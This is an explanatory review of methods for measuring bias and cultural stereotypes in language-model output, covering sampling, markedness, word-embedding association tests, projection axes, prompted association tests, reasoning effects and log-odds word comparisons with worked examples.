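# Measuring Bias and Cultural Stereotypes in Text Written by Language Models

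## What is measured, and why sociologists and linguists measure it

Language models are computer programs that write text, such as stories, essays, answers to questions, comments on schoolwork and lesson plans. When they write about people, they give them names, jobs, families and habits, and these details form patterns over thousands of texts. For example, some groups appear much more often than others, and doctors tend to come from different groups than patients. Researchers measure these patterns to find out how models portray social groups and cultures. Many of their methods are older than language models. Sociologists developed them to study books and newspapers, and linguists to study large collections of ordinary writing and speech.

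### How a model comes to write what it writes

Training starts from a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The program predicts the next word (or token, which may be a piece of a word) from the words before it. After each attempt, an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the word that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model, which continues any text the way the training texts tended to continue. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2025) argue in *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling* that it is therefore always a model of some *variety of language*, meaning a type of language that depends on who produces it, in what situation and in what period. The model reproduces the variety in its training text, though its developers may not know which variety they have collected. Linguists treat a body of text as a sample, and a carelessly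 drawn sample misrepresents the people it came from.

A base model makes a poor assistant because it may continue a question with more questions. Developers therefore add instruction tuning, a later stage of training in which the model learns from example answers how to follow requests. OpenAI made ChatGPT by adapting a GPT-3.5 base model for dialogue. Instruction tuning can also change how a model writes about groups. In *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) had 56 models of the time complete sentences such as "We are ...". Almost all the base models, but only some of the instruction-tuned ones, associated the speaker's own group with good things and outsiders with bad things.

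The same request produces a different text each time because of sampling. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software draws one word at random according to those probabilities. Before the draw, the software adjusts the probabilities using a setting called temperature (T). It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that after "The nurse picked up" a model gives "her" 80%, "his" 15% and "their" 5%. At temperature 1 these probabilities don't change. At 0.5 "her" rises to about 96%, at 2 it falls to about 59%, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely word.

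Researchers collect many stories because they can learn almost nothing about the 80% from one story about a nurse, but can estimate it fairly well from a thousand.

Raising the temperature does not make a biased model impartial. In *B-score* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o kept choosing 7 when it had to pick a digit, and it still did so about 40% of the time at temperature 1.5. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) explains that temperature can only add randomness to the probabilities a model already has. The same paper warns against treating repeated runs of one model as answers from many people, because the runs vary around one fixed judgement, while people's judgements actually differ. The larger patterns also depend little on temperature. *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of how political neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt, regenerated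 the texts of five models at temperature 0 instead of 0.7 and found nearly the same differences between languages and topics (a correlation of 0.967).

### Stereotypes, cultural bias and the unstated default

A stereotype is a generalised belief that members of a social group share certain traits, roles or circumstances. A researcher who finds a pattern in a model's output therefore still needs evidence that people hold the matching belief. *Rethinking Research on Stereotypes* (Shejole and Bhattacharyya, 2026) describes a scheme with five parts: the group, the attribute, the relation between the two, the community that holds the belief, and the period in which it does. "Scots are thrifty" is incomplete under this scheme because it leaves out the community and the period. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) uses a narrower definition, counting only traits that earlier research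 has tied to a group and that help maintain an existing social hierarchy.

Cultural bias is a systematic tendency to favour, omit or misportray some cultures, judged against a stated standard of comparison. Researchers compare a model's outputs with equal shares among countries, population statistics, human writing, or what the same model writes for another prompt, and the same texts can look biased by one standard but not by another. For example, if a model sets six in ten stories in the United States, that is far too many by equal shares or world population, but it may be about right compared with published English fiction.

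Linguists contributed the idea of markedness, which comes from grammar, where an English plural carries an ending that the singular lacks. As Cheng and colleagues recount, later scholars extended the idea to social categories, where speakers treat one category as the unstated default and name the others as departures from it. For example, American texts usually leave a white person's race unmentioned but often label everyone else's. Similarly, "actor" was long the general word for the profession, while "actress" marked the performer as a woman.

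Writers mention what they think readers would not assume, so a label can be evidence that the thing it describes is rare. This makes simple word counts misleading. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) points out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse". Someone who counted only adjacent words would wrongly conclude that nursing is a man's job.

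### The harms the studies look for

Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, looked for omission, subordination and stereotyping in 500,000 texts written by five models from 2023: ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Their prompts never mentioned race, gender or sexual orientation, and the models supplied the characters' names and pronouns. Half the prompts were for stories about equals, such as two people on a date, and half were for stories in which one character has more power than the other, such as a doctor with a patient.

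*Omission* means that a group is missing, or much rarer than the standard of comparison would predict. *Subordination* means that it appears mainly in dependent roles, such as the patient or the pupil who needs help. A group can appear often and still be subordinated if most of its members are in the stories to be rescued. *Stereotyping* concerns the traits that characters are given, many of which are compliments. Bolukbasi and colleagues cite what psychologists call benevolent sexism, the habit of praising women as helpful or attractive. Such praise can do harm if it takes the place of words like "professional".

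Some studies look for a further harm, the portrayal of a group's members as all alike. Social psychologists have long known that people see more variety in dominant groups than in subordinate ones. In *The Effect of Group Status on the Variability of Group Representations*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) looked for the same pattern in ChatGPT's writing by measuring how similar its texts about each group were to one another. According to the survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), they found that the texts about subordinate groups were more uniform, particularly where the groups differed by race. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) compared models' answers with people's. Across 100 responses to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of five possible answers, a narrower spread than human respondents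 gave.

Similarity is easy to overstate, though. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a well-known claim that models all write the same thing. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, 20% to 32% passed the original study's threshold for sameness. Because texts on the same subject resemble each other anyway, a finding that a model portrays some group as uniform needs a comparison with texts about another group, written in response to an otherwise identical prompt.

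The harms overlap. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) treats both omission (which it calls erasure) and stereotyping as forms of sameness, because in each case the model falls back on a default. Correcting one harm can also create another, as when a developer addresses omission by adding more characters from a missing group but gives them all the same kind of grandmother and the same recipes.

Shieh and colleagues measured bias in texts, not its effect on readers. They infer harm to readers from earlier psychological experiments on stereotype threat, which found that reminding people of a stereotype about their group can lower their performance.

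### Warmth and competence

Researchers usually compare stereotypes using the stereotype content model from social psychology, which rates every group on warmth and competence. Warmth is how good people think a group's intentions are, and it falls when they see the group as a competitor. Competence is how capable they think the group is, and it rises with the group's status. Shejole and Bhattacharyya list the four combinations. People admire groups they consider warm and competent, most often their own. They pity groups they consider warm but incapable, such as the elderly or people with disabilities. They envy high-status outsiders who seem capable but cold, and feel contempt for groups they rate low on both.

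The scheme explains why a friendly tone is weak evidence that a text is free of stereotypes. A story about a sweet, confused old man would score well on measures of positive language, but it portrays him as warm and incompetent, the combination that the scheme associates with pity.

The agency–beliefs–communion model is an alternative to the two dimensions of warmth and competence. It holds that people who choose their own way to sort groups do so by socioeconomic power and ideology, and that judgements of warmth follow from those. Psychologists still disagree about which model is right, so a study that scores texts for warmth and competence relies on a disputed choice of dimensions and may miss a difference in politics or religion that readers would notice first.

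### One finding, two readings

In 2013 Google researchers introduced word2vec, a method for making word embeddings. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. The numbers are learned from the contexts in which the word appears, so words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. Bolukbasi and colleagues examined embeddings learned from Google News articles, with 300 numbers for each word. The occupations closest to "she" included homemaker, nurse, receptionist and librarian, while those closest to "he" included maestro, skipper, philosopher and captain.

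They treated this as a fault because embeddings were going into search engines and software that reads job applications. A search for a computer science student might rank John's page above Mary's only because of the name. They devised a procedure to remove gender from words that ought to be neutral while leaving pairs like "king" and "queen" intact. Before the procedure, a majority of their American raters judged 19% of the top 150 automatically generated analogies to be gender stereotypes. Afterwards, the figure was 6%. They answered the objection that one should debias society instead of word embeddings by saying that computer systems should at the very least not amplify society's bias.

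In *The Geometry of Culture*, the sociologists Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) treat embeddings as a way to measure culture. They argue that embeddings contain bias because they accurately reflect cultures full of it, and that people studying culture will rarely want to remove it. Keeping the bias lets researchers study how Americans' ideas of gender and class changed together over the twentieth century, even though they can't survey people who have since died.

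People disagree about bias in models mostly because they use the models for different purposes. Nobody wants a hiring tool to reproduce the prejudices of the 1950s, but a historian of the 1950s needs a model that does. Large language models are harder for the historian to use. Nelson and Einhorn, in *Quantifying Culture from Embeddings to Generation*, point out that an embedding used to come from a known set of texts, such as nineteenth-century Southern narratives, and so represented a particular social world. A modern model mixes languages, periods and communities, so it doesn't represent any one point of view. They see this as one reason why worries about sameness have joined the older worries about bias. Instruction tuning makes the output even harder to use as a record of culture, because it changes the output on purpose. What a chatbot writes about nurses is therefore weak evidence of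 what any society believes, though it is good evidence of what the chatbot's readers will be reading.

### From recognition tests to free writing

For some years the standard way to check a language model for stereotypes was a recognition test, in which the model chooses among fixed answers or completes a prepared sentence. *Computational Modeling of Stereotype Content in Text* describes two of the best known, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, as hand-made collections of common stereotypes. CrowS-Pairs compares the probabilities a model assigns to two nearly identical sentences about different groups. In BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, the model reads a short scene with two people and must say which of them did something. Often the scene does not give enough information to decide, and the right answer is that one cannot tell.

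The best models now hardly ever get this wrong. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.7% on BBQ. Anthropic, its developer, still includes BBQ in its safety report for the later Claude Opus 4.8. A fall in the score would be worth knowing about, but researchers can no longer use BBQ to tell good models from better ones when all of them score this high.

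This kind of test also measures the wrong skill for most purposes. A model can decline to guess which of two people stole the wallet and still, when asked for a story, make the thief an immigrant more often than chance would. Cheng and colleagues add that a hand-made collection of stereotypes can only contain those its makers thought of, and tends to miss flattering ones. Researchers have therefore moved to open-ended generation, in which the model writes free text and they analyse many texts together. They need many texts because modern models seldom write anything offensive in a single story. Le Jeune and colleagues analysed about 650,000 stories by 23 recent models and found harmful associations in every model, including those that do best on BBQ.

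### The steps every study shares

Whatever the method, the work runs through the same six steps, and each involves a choice that affects the result.

1. **Choose the groups.** Cheng and colleagues crossed five racial or ethnic groups with three genders. Shieh and colleagues wanted seven racial categories, but the voter records they used to link first names to race had only five, and counted many Middle Eastern people as white.
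2. **Write the prompts.** A prompt can name the group ("Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself."), which reveals how a model portrays it. Or it can leave the group open, which reveals whether the group appears at all.
3. **Collect the texts.** Cheng and colleagues gathered 90 self-descriptions per group from each model, at temperature 1 for the sake of variety. Shieh and colleagues ran each prompt 1,000 times per model. Le Jeune and colleagues ran each prompt once, but combined 79 character attributes with 36 situations, which makes 2,844 stories per model in each language.
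4. **Turn text into numbers.** Researchers count words, pronouns or names, or have another language model read each story and record who is in it. Errors at this step pass straight into the findings. A character called Joy could be of any race, so Shieh and colleagues split such a name across categories in proportion to the real people who bear it.
5. **Compare.** The numbers mean something only next to a standard of comparison, together with a statistical test of whether chance could explain the gap.
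6. **Interpret.** A statistical association is not yet a stereotype. Models link old age with retirement and farming with the countryside, and few readers would object to either. Someone has to decide which associations do harm, and Le Jeune and colleagues left that to 247 people in Britain, whose sense of what is insulting may not match that of a reader in Cairo or Delhi.

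## Measuring associations between words

To compare how texts portray two groups, researchers must first turn the texts into numbers. Much of the work on stereotypes in text began with word embeddings, and some current tests of chatbots developed from that work.

### Word embeddings and cosine similarity

Word2vec, the method that Kozlowski and colleagues mainly used to make word embeddings, learns the numbers for each word by moving through a text a few words at a time. It predicts the middle word from the words around it, or the surrounding words from the middle one, and adjusts the numbers to make the right answer more likely. Each time "nurse" appears in contexts where "she" and "her" also appear, its numbers move a little closer to theirs, and "engineer" moves towards "he" and "him" in the same way. Two words such as "doctor" and "lawyer" can end up close without ever appearing together,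 because both occur near words like "work" and "job".

Each list of numbers can be pictured as an arrow, or vector, in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. Researchers measure how close two words are by the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

To get u · v, one multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results, and |u| is the length of the arrow u. For the arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3), u · v is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. The cosine is 1 when two arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The arrows' lengths don't affect it, so researchers often scale every arrow to length 1 first, which makes the cosine equal to u · v.

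A single cosine is hard to interpret because most words have several meanings. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) point out that if "programmer" is closer to "man" than to "woman", that suggests a stereotype but is far from conclusive. They therefore compared whole lists of words.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

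The method is modeled on the Implicit Association Test, a psychological experiment that Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. Participants sort words as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects share a key with unpleasant ones. In another, the pairing is reversed. People are much faster with the first pairing, and psychologists take the difference in reaction time as a measure of how strongly people associate the concepts.

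Caliskan-Islam and her co-authors replaced reaction time with cosine similarity. *Science* published the work in 2017, and the method became known as the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. It needs two lists of target words, X and Y (flowers and insects, say), and two lists of attribute words, A and B (pleasant and unpleasant words). In the notation of *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020), each target word w first gets a score:

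s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

The score is positive if the word is closer to A than to B. The effect size, d, then compares the two target lists:

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the words in X and Y

In an example with invented similarities, X contains "engineer" and "carpenter", Y contains "nurse" and "librarian", A contains only "he", and B contains only "she".

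| Word | Similarity to "he" | Similarity to "she" | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| carpenter | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| nurse | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| librarian | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.10 |

The scores average 0.10 in X and −0.15 in Y, a gap of 0.25. Their standard deviation is about 0.135, so d is about 1.86, close to the maximum of 2.

A permutation test then checks whether chance could explain the gap. The researcher divides the target words between the two lists in every possible way and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the original. Four words can fill two lists of two in only six ways. The original arrangement gives the largest gap of the six, so the probability is one in six, and even this nearly perfect separation could easily be due to chance. Real tests use longer lists, such as the flower and insect lists of 25 words each, which can be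 rearranged in more than 100 trillion ways.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues ran the test on GloVe, a widely used embedding learned from web text. They took their word lists from the original experiments, dropping a few names that were too rare in that text.

| Comparison (pleasant against unpleasant words) | Effect size in people | Effect size in GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | 1.35 | 1.50 |
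| Musical instruments and weapons | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American and African American names | 1.17 | 1.41 |

The two columns measure different things. In the experiments, which had 26 to 32 participants each, the effect size depends on how much people vary. The embedding averages over everyone who wrote the texts, so its effect size depends on how much the words vary. The effect size also shows how cleanly the two lists separate, not how large the differences are, so d would still be 1.86 if every score in the invented example were a hundred times smaller. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) recommends treating WEAT results with caution because Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that the test systematically overestimates bias.

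One of the comparisons was meant to explain discrimination in hiring. In an earlier experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered about 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicants' names, and résumés with European American names received 50% more invitations to interview. In GloVe, these names were also closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50 or 1.28 depending on the list of pleasant words. This shows that the attitude is present in the language, but it is an assumption that pleasant associations lead to more interviews.

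Caliskan-Islam and her co-authors also compared the embedding with US government statistics and recovered the proportions of women in different occupations from it. An association in an embedding can therefore be a prejudice, a harmless preference for flowers or an accurate reflection of who does which job, and the test does not distinguish between these.

### An axis made from opposed words

Embeddings can solve analogies by arithmetic. If one subtracts the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adds those for "woman", the result is close to "queen". Kozlowski and colleagues explain this by saying that "woman" minus "man" is roughly one step in a direction that represents gender. "She" minus "he" and "her" minus "him" are roughly the same step. They therefore average the differences of several such pairs to get an axis:

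axis = average of (first word − second word) over all the pairs

They then project other words onto the axis. For arrows of length 1, this means taking the cosine between the word and the axis. With masculine words first in each pair, a positive result means a word has masculine associations, and a negative result means it has feminine ones. Pairs like "rich" and "poor" give an axis for class, and pairs like "black" and "white" give one for race.

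An invented example shows why averaging several word pairs helps. Suppose each word has only two numbers, the first reflecting gender and the second something irrelevant, such as formality. (In a real embedding, no single number has such a clear meaning.) "Man" minus "woman" is (0.6, 0.3), "he" minus "she" is (0.6, −0.1), and "him" minus "her" is (0.6, −0.2). "Steak" is (0.6, 0.8) and "salad" is (−0.6, 0.8). On an axis made from "man" and "woman" alone, steak scores 0.89 and salad −0.18, so salad looks almost neutral. Averaging the three differences cancels the irrelevant parts and gives (0.6, 0). On that axis, steak scores 0.6 and salad −0.6.

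The WEAT score is almost the same as a word's projection onto an axis. For word vectors of length 1, s(w, A, B) equals w · (average of A − average of B), which is the projection of w onto the axis from B to A, multiplied by the length of that axis. Both methods therefore rank words in the same order when they use the same anchor words (the words that define the two ends of the axis).

To test whether the axes match what people think, Kozlowski and his co-authors surveyed 398 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. The respondents rated 59 items, including foods, sports, jobs and first names, on scales from 0 to 100. One question was how masculine or feminine a steak is. The researchers then correlated the average ratings with the projections in four embeddings.

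For gender, the correlations were 0.88 in an embedding of Google News articles, 0.90 in one of web pages, 0.87 in one of Wikipedia and 0.78 in one of books. For class, they were between 0.40 and 0.60. For race, they ranged from 0.70 in the news to 0.17 in the books, many of which were technical or scientific and contained little about everyday life. The researchers had also converted the book text to lower case, which left four word pairs for race instead of six.

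These correlations are probably higher than they would be for ordinary vocabulary, because the researchers chose items that differ strongly in their associations. The method did poorly where the differences were small. Among pairs that the respondents rated differently for race, the news embedding correctly ordered every pair of first names but only 51.8% of the pairs of clothing items, barely better than chance.

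An association can match survey answers and still be false. African American musicians in Detroit helped to create techno in the 1980s, but techno fell towards the white end of the race axis in both the survey and the news embedding. This is useful for studying stereotypes because it suggests that the method measures what people believe, even when they are mistaken.

Researchers can also compare the axes with each other. An angle of 90 degrees between the gender and class axes means that gender and class are unrelated in the texts, and any other angle means that they are linked. Kozlowski and his co-authors trained a separate embedding on American books from each decade of the twentieth century and found that this link changed slowly but persistently. To check that such results don't depend on a few unusual books, they propose splitting the texts into 20 random parts, training an embedding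 on each and seeing how much the measurements vary. The measurements vary most for words that are rare or that writers use in very different ways.

### Does similarity measure the right thing?

*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often take a similarity score and rename it "bias", "novelty" or "creativity" without checking that it measures that concept. The numbers that represent a text also reflect its topic, style, length and author. The paper cites both the WEAT paper and work by Kozlowski and colleagues as examples of this practice, though it acknowledges that some researchers check their measures more carefully than others.

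Their argument has two parts. They first prove that a program cannot isolate a concept by studying texts alone. They assume that each text results from a concept, c, and a set of irrelevant attributes, z, all of which are independent and follow the same bell-shaped distribution. Plotted as points, these factors form a round cloud that looks the same however one rotates it. One can therefore replace the original factors with rotated ones, each a mixture of c and z, and adjust the process that turns them into text so that it produces exactly the same texts. The texts alone therefore cannot determine which set of factors is the real one.

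The assumptions are strong, since in real texts gender is not independent of occupation and the cloud need not be round. The proof fails without these assumptions, although its conclusion might still hold for other reasons. It also applies only to methods that use no information besides the texts.

Methods with anchor words do use such information, because a person who knows what "he" and "she" mean chose the anchors. Rotating the whole space doesn't affect these methods either, because "steak" turns together with "he" and "she" and the angles between them stay the same. The proof therefore doesn't apply to WEAT or to axes built from word pairs.

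Two texts can look almost identical by cosine similarity even if they are opposites on the concept of interest, because they share a topic. Suppose their values on the concept are 1 and −1, and the part of each vector that represents the shared topic has length 10. Their cosine is then (−1 + 100)/101, or 0.98. These proportions are realistic. Kozlowski and his co-authors found that the gender axis accounts for only 0.57% of the variation in the Google News embedding, so nearly all of a raw similarity score reflects something other than gender.

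Anchor words remove part of this problem because subtracting "she" from "he" cancels whatever the two have in common, such as being short, frequent pronouns. Subtraction does not cancel unintended differences between the anchors. For example, "black" and "white" are also colours that have long stood for bad and good. Adding more pairs helps only if the new pairs don't share the same flaw. The proof therefore doesn't apply to anchor words, but some of the practical difficulty remains, and how much has to be checked for each axis. By that standard, the evidence is good for the gender axis and moderate for the class axis, but the race axis in the book embedding should not be used.

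Li and her co-authors suggest remedies at each stage. Researchers can remove irrelevant material such as names from the texts, train the embedding to ignore known distractions, or change the score. To change the score, they have a language model rewrite a text to remove the concept but keep the topic, then subtract the rewritten text's score from the original's. The difference should mainly reflect the concept, provided that the rewriting changed nothing else.

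### Whose associations are they?

An embedding trained on a known set of texts reflects an identifiable point of view. Nelson and Einhorn describe how Nelson used this in a 2021 study of narratives from the nineteenth-century American South. By adding and subtracting the vectors for race and gender, Nelson obtained separate positions for Black women and White women, and measured how close each was to different areas of life. Both groups were closer to the domestic sphere than men were, but Black women were more strongly associated with the economy and White women with culture. An axis for gender alone would not have shown this difference, which reflects a society where Black women were forced to work and White women had access to cultural institutions.

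Other sociologists have used embeddings to track associations over time. Nelson and Einhorn mention work by Boutyline and colleagues on changing gender stereotypes, as well as studies of body size and of etiquette.

Large language models are more flexible than older embeddings, which have one list of numbers per word. A modern model computes a new list each time from the surrounding text, so "bank" gets different numbers next to "river" and next to "loan". But such a model also mixes many perspectives that are hard to separate, and Nelson and Einhorn worry that further growth will make this worse. They cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that capable models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they learn broader tasks. Under this hypothesis, each new task rules out some ways of representing the world, larger models are better at finding the few that remain,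 and training favours the simplest of those. If the hypothesis is right, which is not yet established, a larger model would be even less useful as a record of any one community.

Nelson and Einhorn discuss two possible remedies. One is steering, in which researchers find the internal feature of a model that corresponds to a concept and strengthen it. They tried this with features related to cats in Gemma, an open model from Google. At a strength of 192, the model wrote coherently from a cat's point of view, but at 300 it produced nonsense. The perspective of a suffragist or a factory worker is much more complicated, because it involves a whole set of experiences and beliefs, and nobody has yet shown that steering can recover it.

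The other remedy is to train a language model only on texts from a particular period or community. Talkie-1930 was trained on texts available up to 1930, and TypewriterLM on texts up to 1913. This restores the main advantage of the older embeddings, but a model trained this way does not necessarily reflect the outlook of its cut-off date. In preliminary experiments, Talkie-1930 often wrote as if the date were the late nineteenth or early twentieth century, presumably because its training texts include many older books.

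Either kind of model is difficult to check. A historian will notice the term "African-American" in a text supposedly from the 1910s, but may not notice modern reasoning expressed in period vocabulary.

### Association tests for chatbots

Both remedies serve people who want to study a society. Someone who wants to know what an ordinary chatbot associates with women or with Muslims faces a different obstacle, because companies often keep the internal numbers of their models secret. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, therefore turned the association test into a prompt. The model receives two names or group labels and a shuffled list of words, and writes one of the two labels after each word. For example, it might have to choose between "Julia" and "Ben" for words related to weddings and offices. The score is:

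bias = (share of the words given to group a that fit the stereotype of a) + (share of the words given to group b that fit the stereotype of b) − 1

The score runs from −1 to 1, and random choices give about 0. In one test, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl" and seven to "boy". Five of the subjects assigned to "girl" were in the arts and humanities, and five of those assigned to "boy" were in science, engineering or mathematics, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. When it sorted 16 words between "white" and "black", it assigned all eight positive words to "white" and all eight negative words to "black", which gives the maximum score of 1.

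Bai and her co-authors tested eight models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Alpaca 7B and three sizes of Llama 2 Chat. They used 33,600 different prompts on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found bias for 19 of them. For sexual orientation, the models favoured the marginalised group, gay people. The larger models tended to have higher bias scores. GPT-4 had correctly declined to guess on 98% of the ambiguous questions in BBQ, an older test, so a good result there was a poor predictor of its result on this one.

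The scores need careful interpretation. The race results were strongest when the label was the word "black" and weaker when the labels were African and European names. Some of the difference may come from the meanings of the colour words, a problem that also affects the race axis in embeddings. The prompt also doesn't specify how the model should choose, so its answers may only reflect knowledge of conventional associations, much as a person with no prejudice against men might still match "Julia" with "wedding". The method tests recognition, so it doesn't show what the model would write in a story.

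To test whether these associations affect decisions, Bai and her co-authors added a second test. In one version, the model writes short profiles of Ben and Julia, a married couple, and then recommends who should lead a workshop on management and who should lead one on weddings. GPT-4 tended to give management to Ben. Across the eight models, the decisions disadvantaged the marginalised group more often than chance, although the effect was weaker than in the word test. GPT-4 was much less biased when it judged one person at a time instead of comparing two. Asked this way whether a female student should study science, it said yes 91% of the time.

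In GPT-4, a one-point increase in the association score, the distance from no bias to the maximum, corresponded to about 2.7 times the odds of a discriminatory decision. However, the researchers put both tasks in the same prompt, so some of the link may come from the model staying consistent with the associations it had already written. They also acknowledge that the decisions closely resemble the word test, which makes it uncertain how well the result applies to real uses.

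They also compared the prompted test with embeddings. Because GPT-4's internal numbers are not public, they used OpenAI's separately published embedding models as a stand-in. The correlation between the two measures was 0.36 for individual prompts and 0.72 when they averaged the prompts for each stereotype. The embeddings were therefore a fair guide to which stereotypes were strong, but not to how GPT-4 would answer a given prompt. They also predicted GPT-4's decisions less well than the prompted test did.

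### What happens when models reason first

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test on models from late 2024 and 2025, with and without this reasoning. They used the 15 stereotypes for which Bai and her co-authors had found consistent bias, and ran each test 50 times.

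| Models | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without), o3 (with) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |
| All | 0.488 | 0.299 |

Reasoning sharply reduced the bias in the OpenAI and Anthropic models but made no significant difference in the other two. The Claude result is more convincing than the OpenAI one because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. For OpenAI, they had to compare two models, which may also differ in other ways. The Llama model had no built-in reasoning, so they instructed it to think step by step.

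The association between race and guilt, a stereotype widely recognised as harmful, fell the most. The association for skin tone barely fell, perhaps because "dark" and "light" have many meanings unrelated to people.

Apsel and Jones then tested whether reasoning weakens associations in general. They used words like "cause" and "restore", which people rate as neutral although "cause" usually appears near bad things (damage, illness) and "restore" near good ones (peace, health). The models had these associations too, and reasoning did not reduce them. A likely explanation is that developers train models to avoid social stereotypes but have no reason to remove the negative association of "cause", and that reasoning gives this training more influence on the answer. This remains a guess, because Apsel and Jones did not analyse the reasoning itself. They also warn that the models may really be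 less biased or may just do better on this particular task.

However, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, found biased associations in all ten models they tested, with the highest average scores for race (0.61) and socioeconomic status (0.56). Step-by-step reasoning did not significantly reduce these associations. Models with stronger associations were also more likely to make discriminatory choices in simulated medical decisions, which is some evidence that the link between associations and decisions is not limited to decisions about workshops and drawing competitions.

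## Comparing the words used about different groups

An association test can only find links between words on a researcher's list, but researchers can compare free texts without one. They collect many texts about each of two groups, count every word, and look for words that are much more common in one set than in the other. *Lexicons for Sentiment, Affect, and Connotation*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of 900,000 restaurant reviews. One-star reviews contained more words like "awful", but also more past-tense verbs, more mentions of managers and waiters, and more uses of "we" and "us", which few people would have thought to put on a list of words for bad restaurants.

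In *Marked Personas*, Cheng and colleagues adapted this kind of comparison to language models and called it Marked Words. It has five steps:

1. Ask the model to describe people from a named group and, in an otherwise identical prompt, people from the default group.
2. Count how often each word occurs in each set of descriptions.
3. For each word, calculate how much its odds differ between the two sets, after adding a prior (explained below).
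4. Divide the difference by its uncertainty, which gives a z-score.
5. Keep the words with a z-score above 1.96. These are the marked words.

### The log-odds calculation

The third and fourth steps come from political science. In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) looked for the words that distinguished Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches about abortion. They first scored each word by subtracting its proportion in one party's speeches from its proportion in the other's. This made "to" the leading Democratic word and "the" the leading Republican one, because the proportions of very common words vary most by chance. Deleting the most common words in advance would also have removed "her", which matters in a debate about abortion.

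Ratios had the opposite fault. The words with the most extreme ratios were those that one party had used a few times and the other had never used, such as "church" for the Democrats and "industry" for the Republicans.

Monroe and his co-authors dealt with both faults by adding a prior and by taking account of uncertainty. A prior is an expectation of how often each word occurs in texts of this kind. It enters the calculation as imaginary extra occurrences, and statisticians call this type a Dirichlet prior, after the probability distribution behind it. Researchers often take the expectation from all the texts in a study together, scaled to a chosen number of words. The difference for a word is then:

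δ = log[(y₁ + α) / (n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α)] − log[(y₂ + α) / (n₂ + α₀ − y₂ − α)]

Here y₁ and y₂ are the word's counts in the two sets, n₁ and n₂ are the total numbers of words in each, α is the number of imaginary occurrences of the word, and α₀ is the total number of imaginary words. Each fraction gives the odds of the word, meaning its occurrences divided by those of all other words. The logarithm is the natural one. The variance and the z-score are:

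σ² ≈ 1/(y₁ + α) + 1/(y₂ + α)

z = δ/σ

Suppose "heritage" occurs 60 times in 10,000 words about one group and 10 times in 10,000 words about the other. It makes up 0.35% of all the words, so a prior of 1,000 words contains 3.5 imaginary occurrences. With the prior added to each group's counts, the odds are 63.5/10,936.5 for the first group and 13.5/10,986.5 for the second. The ratio of these odds is about 4.7, and its natural logarithm is about 1.55. The variance is 1/63.5 + 1/13.5, or about 0.09, and its square root is about 0.30. Dividing 1.55 by 0.30 gives a z-score of about 5.2, far above the threshold.

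The table adds two more invented words from the same texts.

| Word | First set | Second set | Prior (α) | Log-odds difference (δ) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heritage | 60 | 10 | 3.5 | 1.55 | 5.2 |
| the | 600 | 550 | 57.5 | 0.08 | 1.5 |
| loom | 3 | 0 | 0.15 | 3.04 | 1.2 |

"Heritage" and "the" each occur 50 more times in the first set than in the second, but 50 is a small difference for a word as common as "the". The rare word "loom" occurs three times in the first set and never in the second, so without a prior its log-odds difference would be infinite. The prior makes the difference finite, though it is still twice as large as the one for "heritage". Dividing by the uncertainty then brings "loom" below the threshold, because three occurrences are very little evidence.

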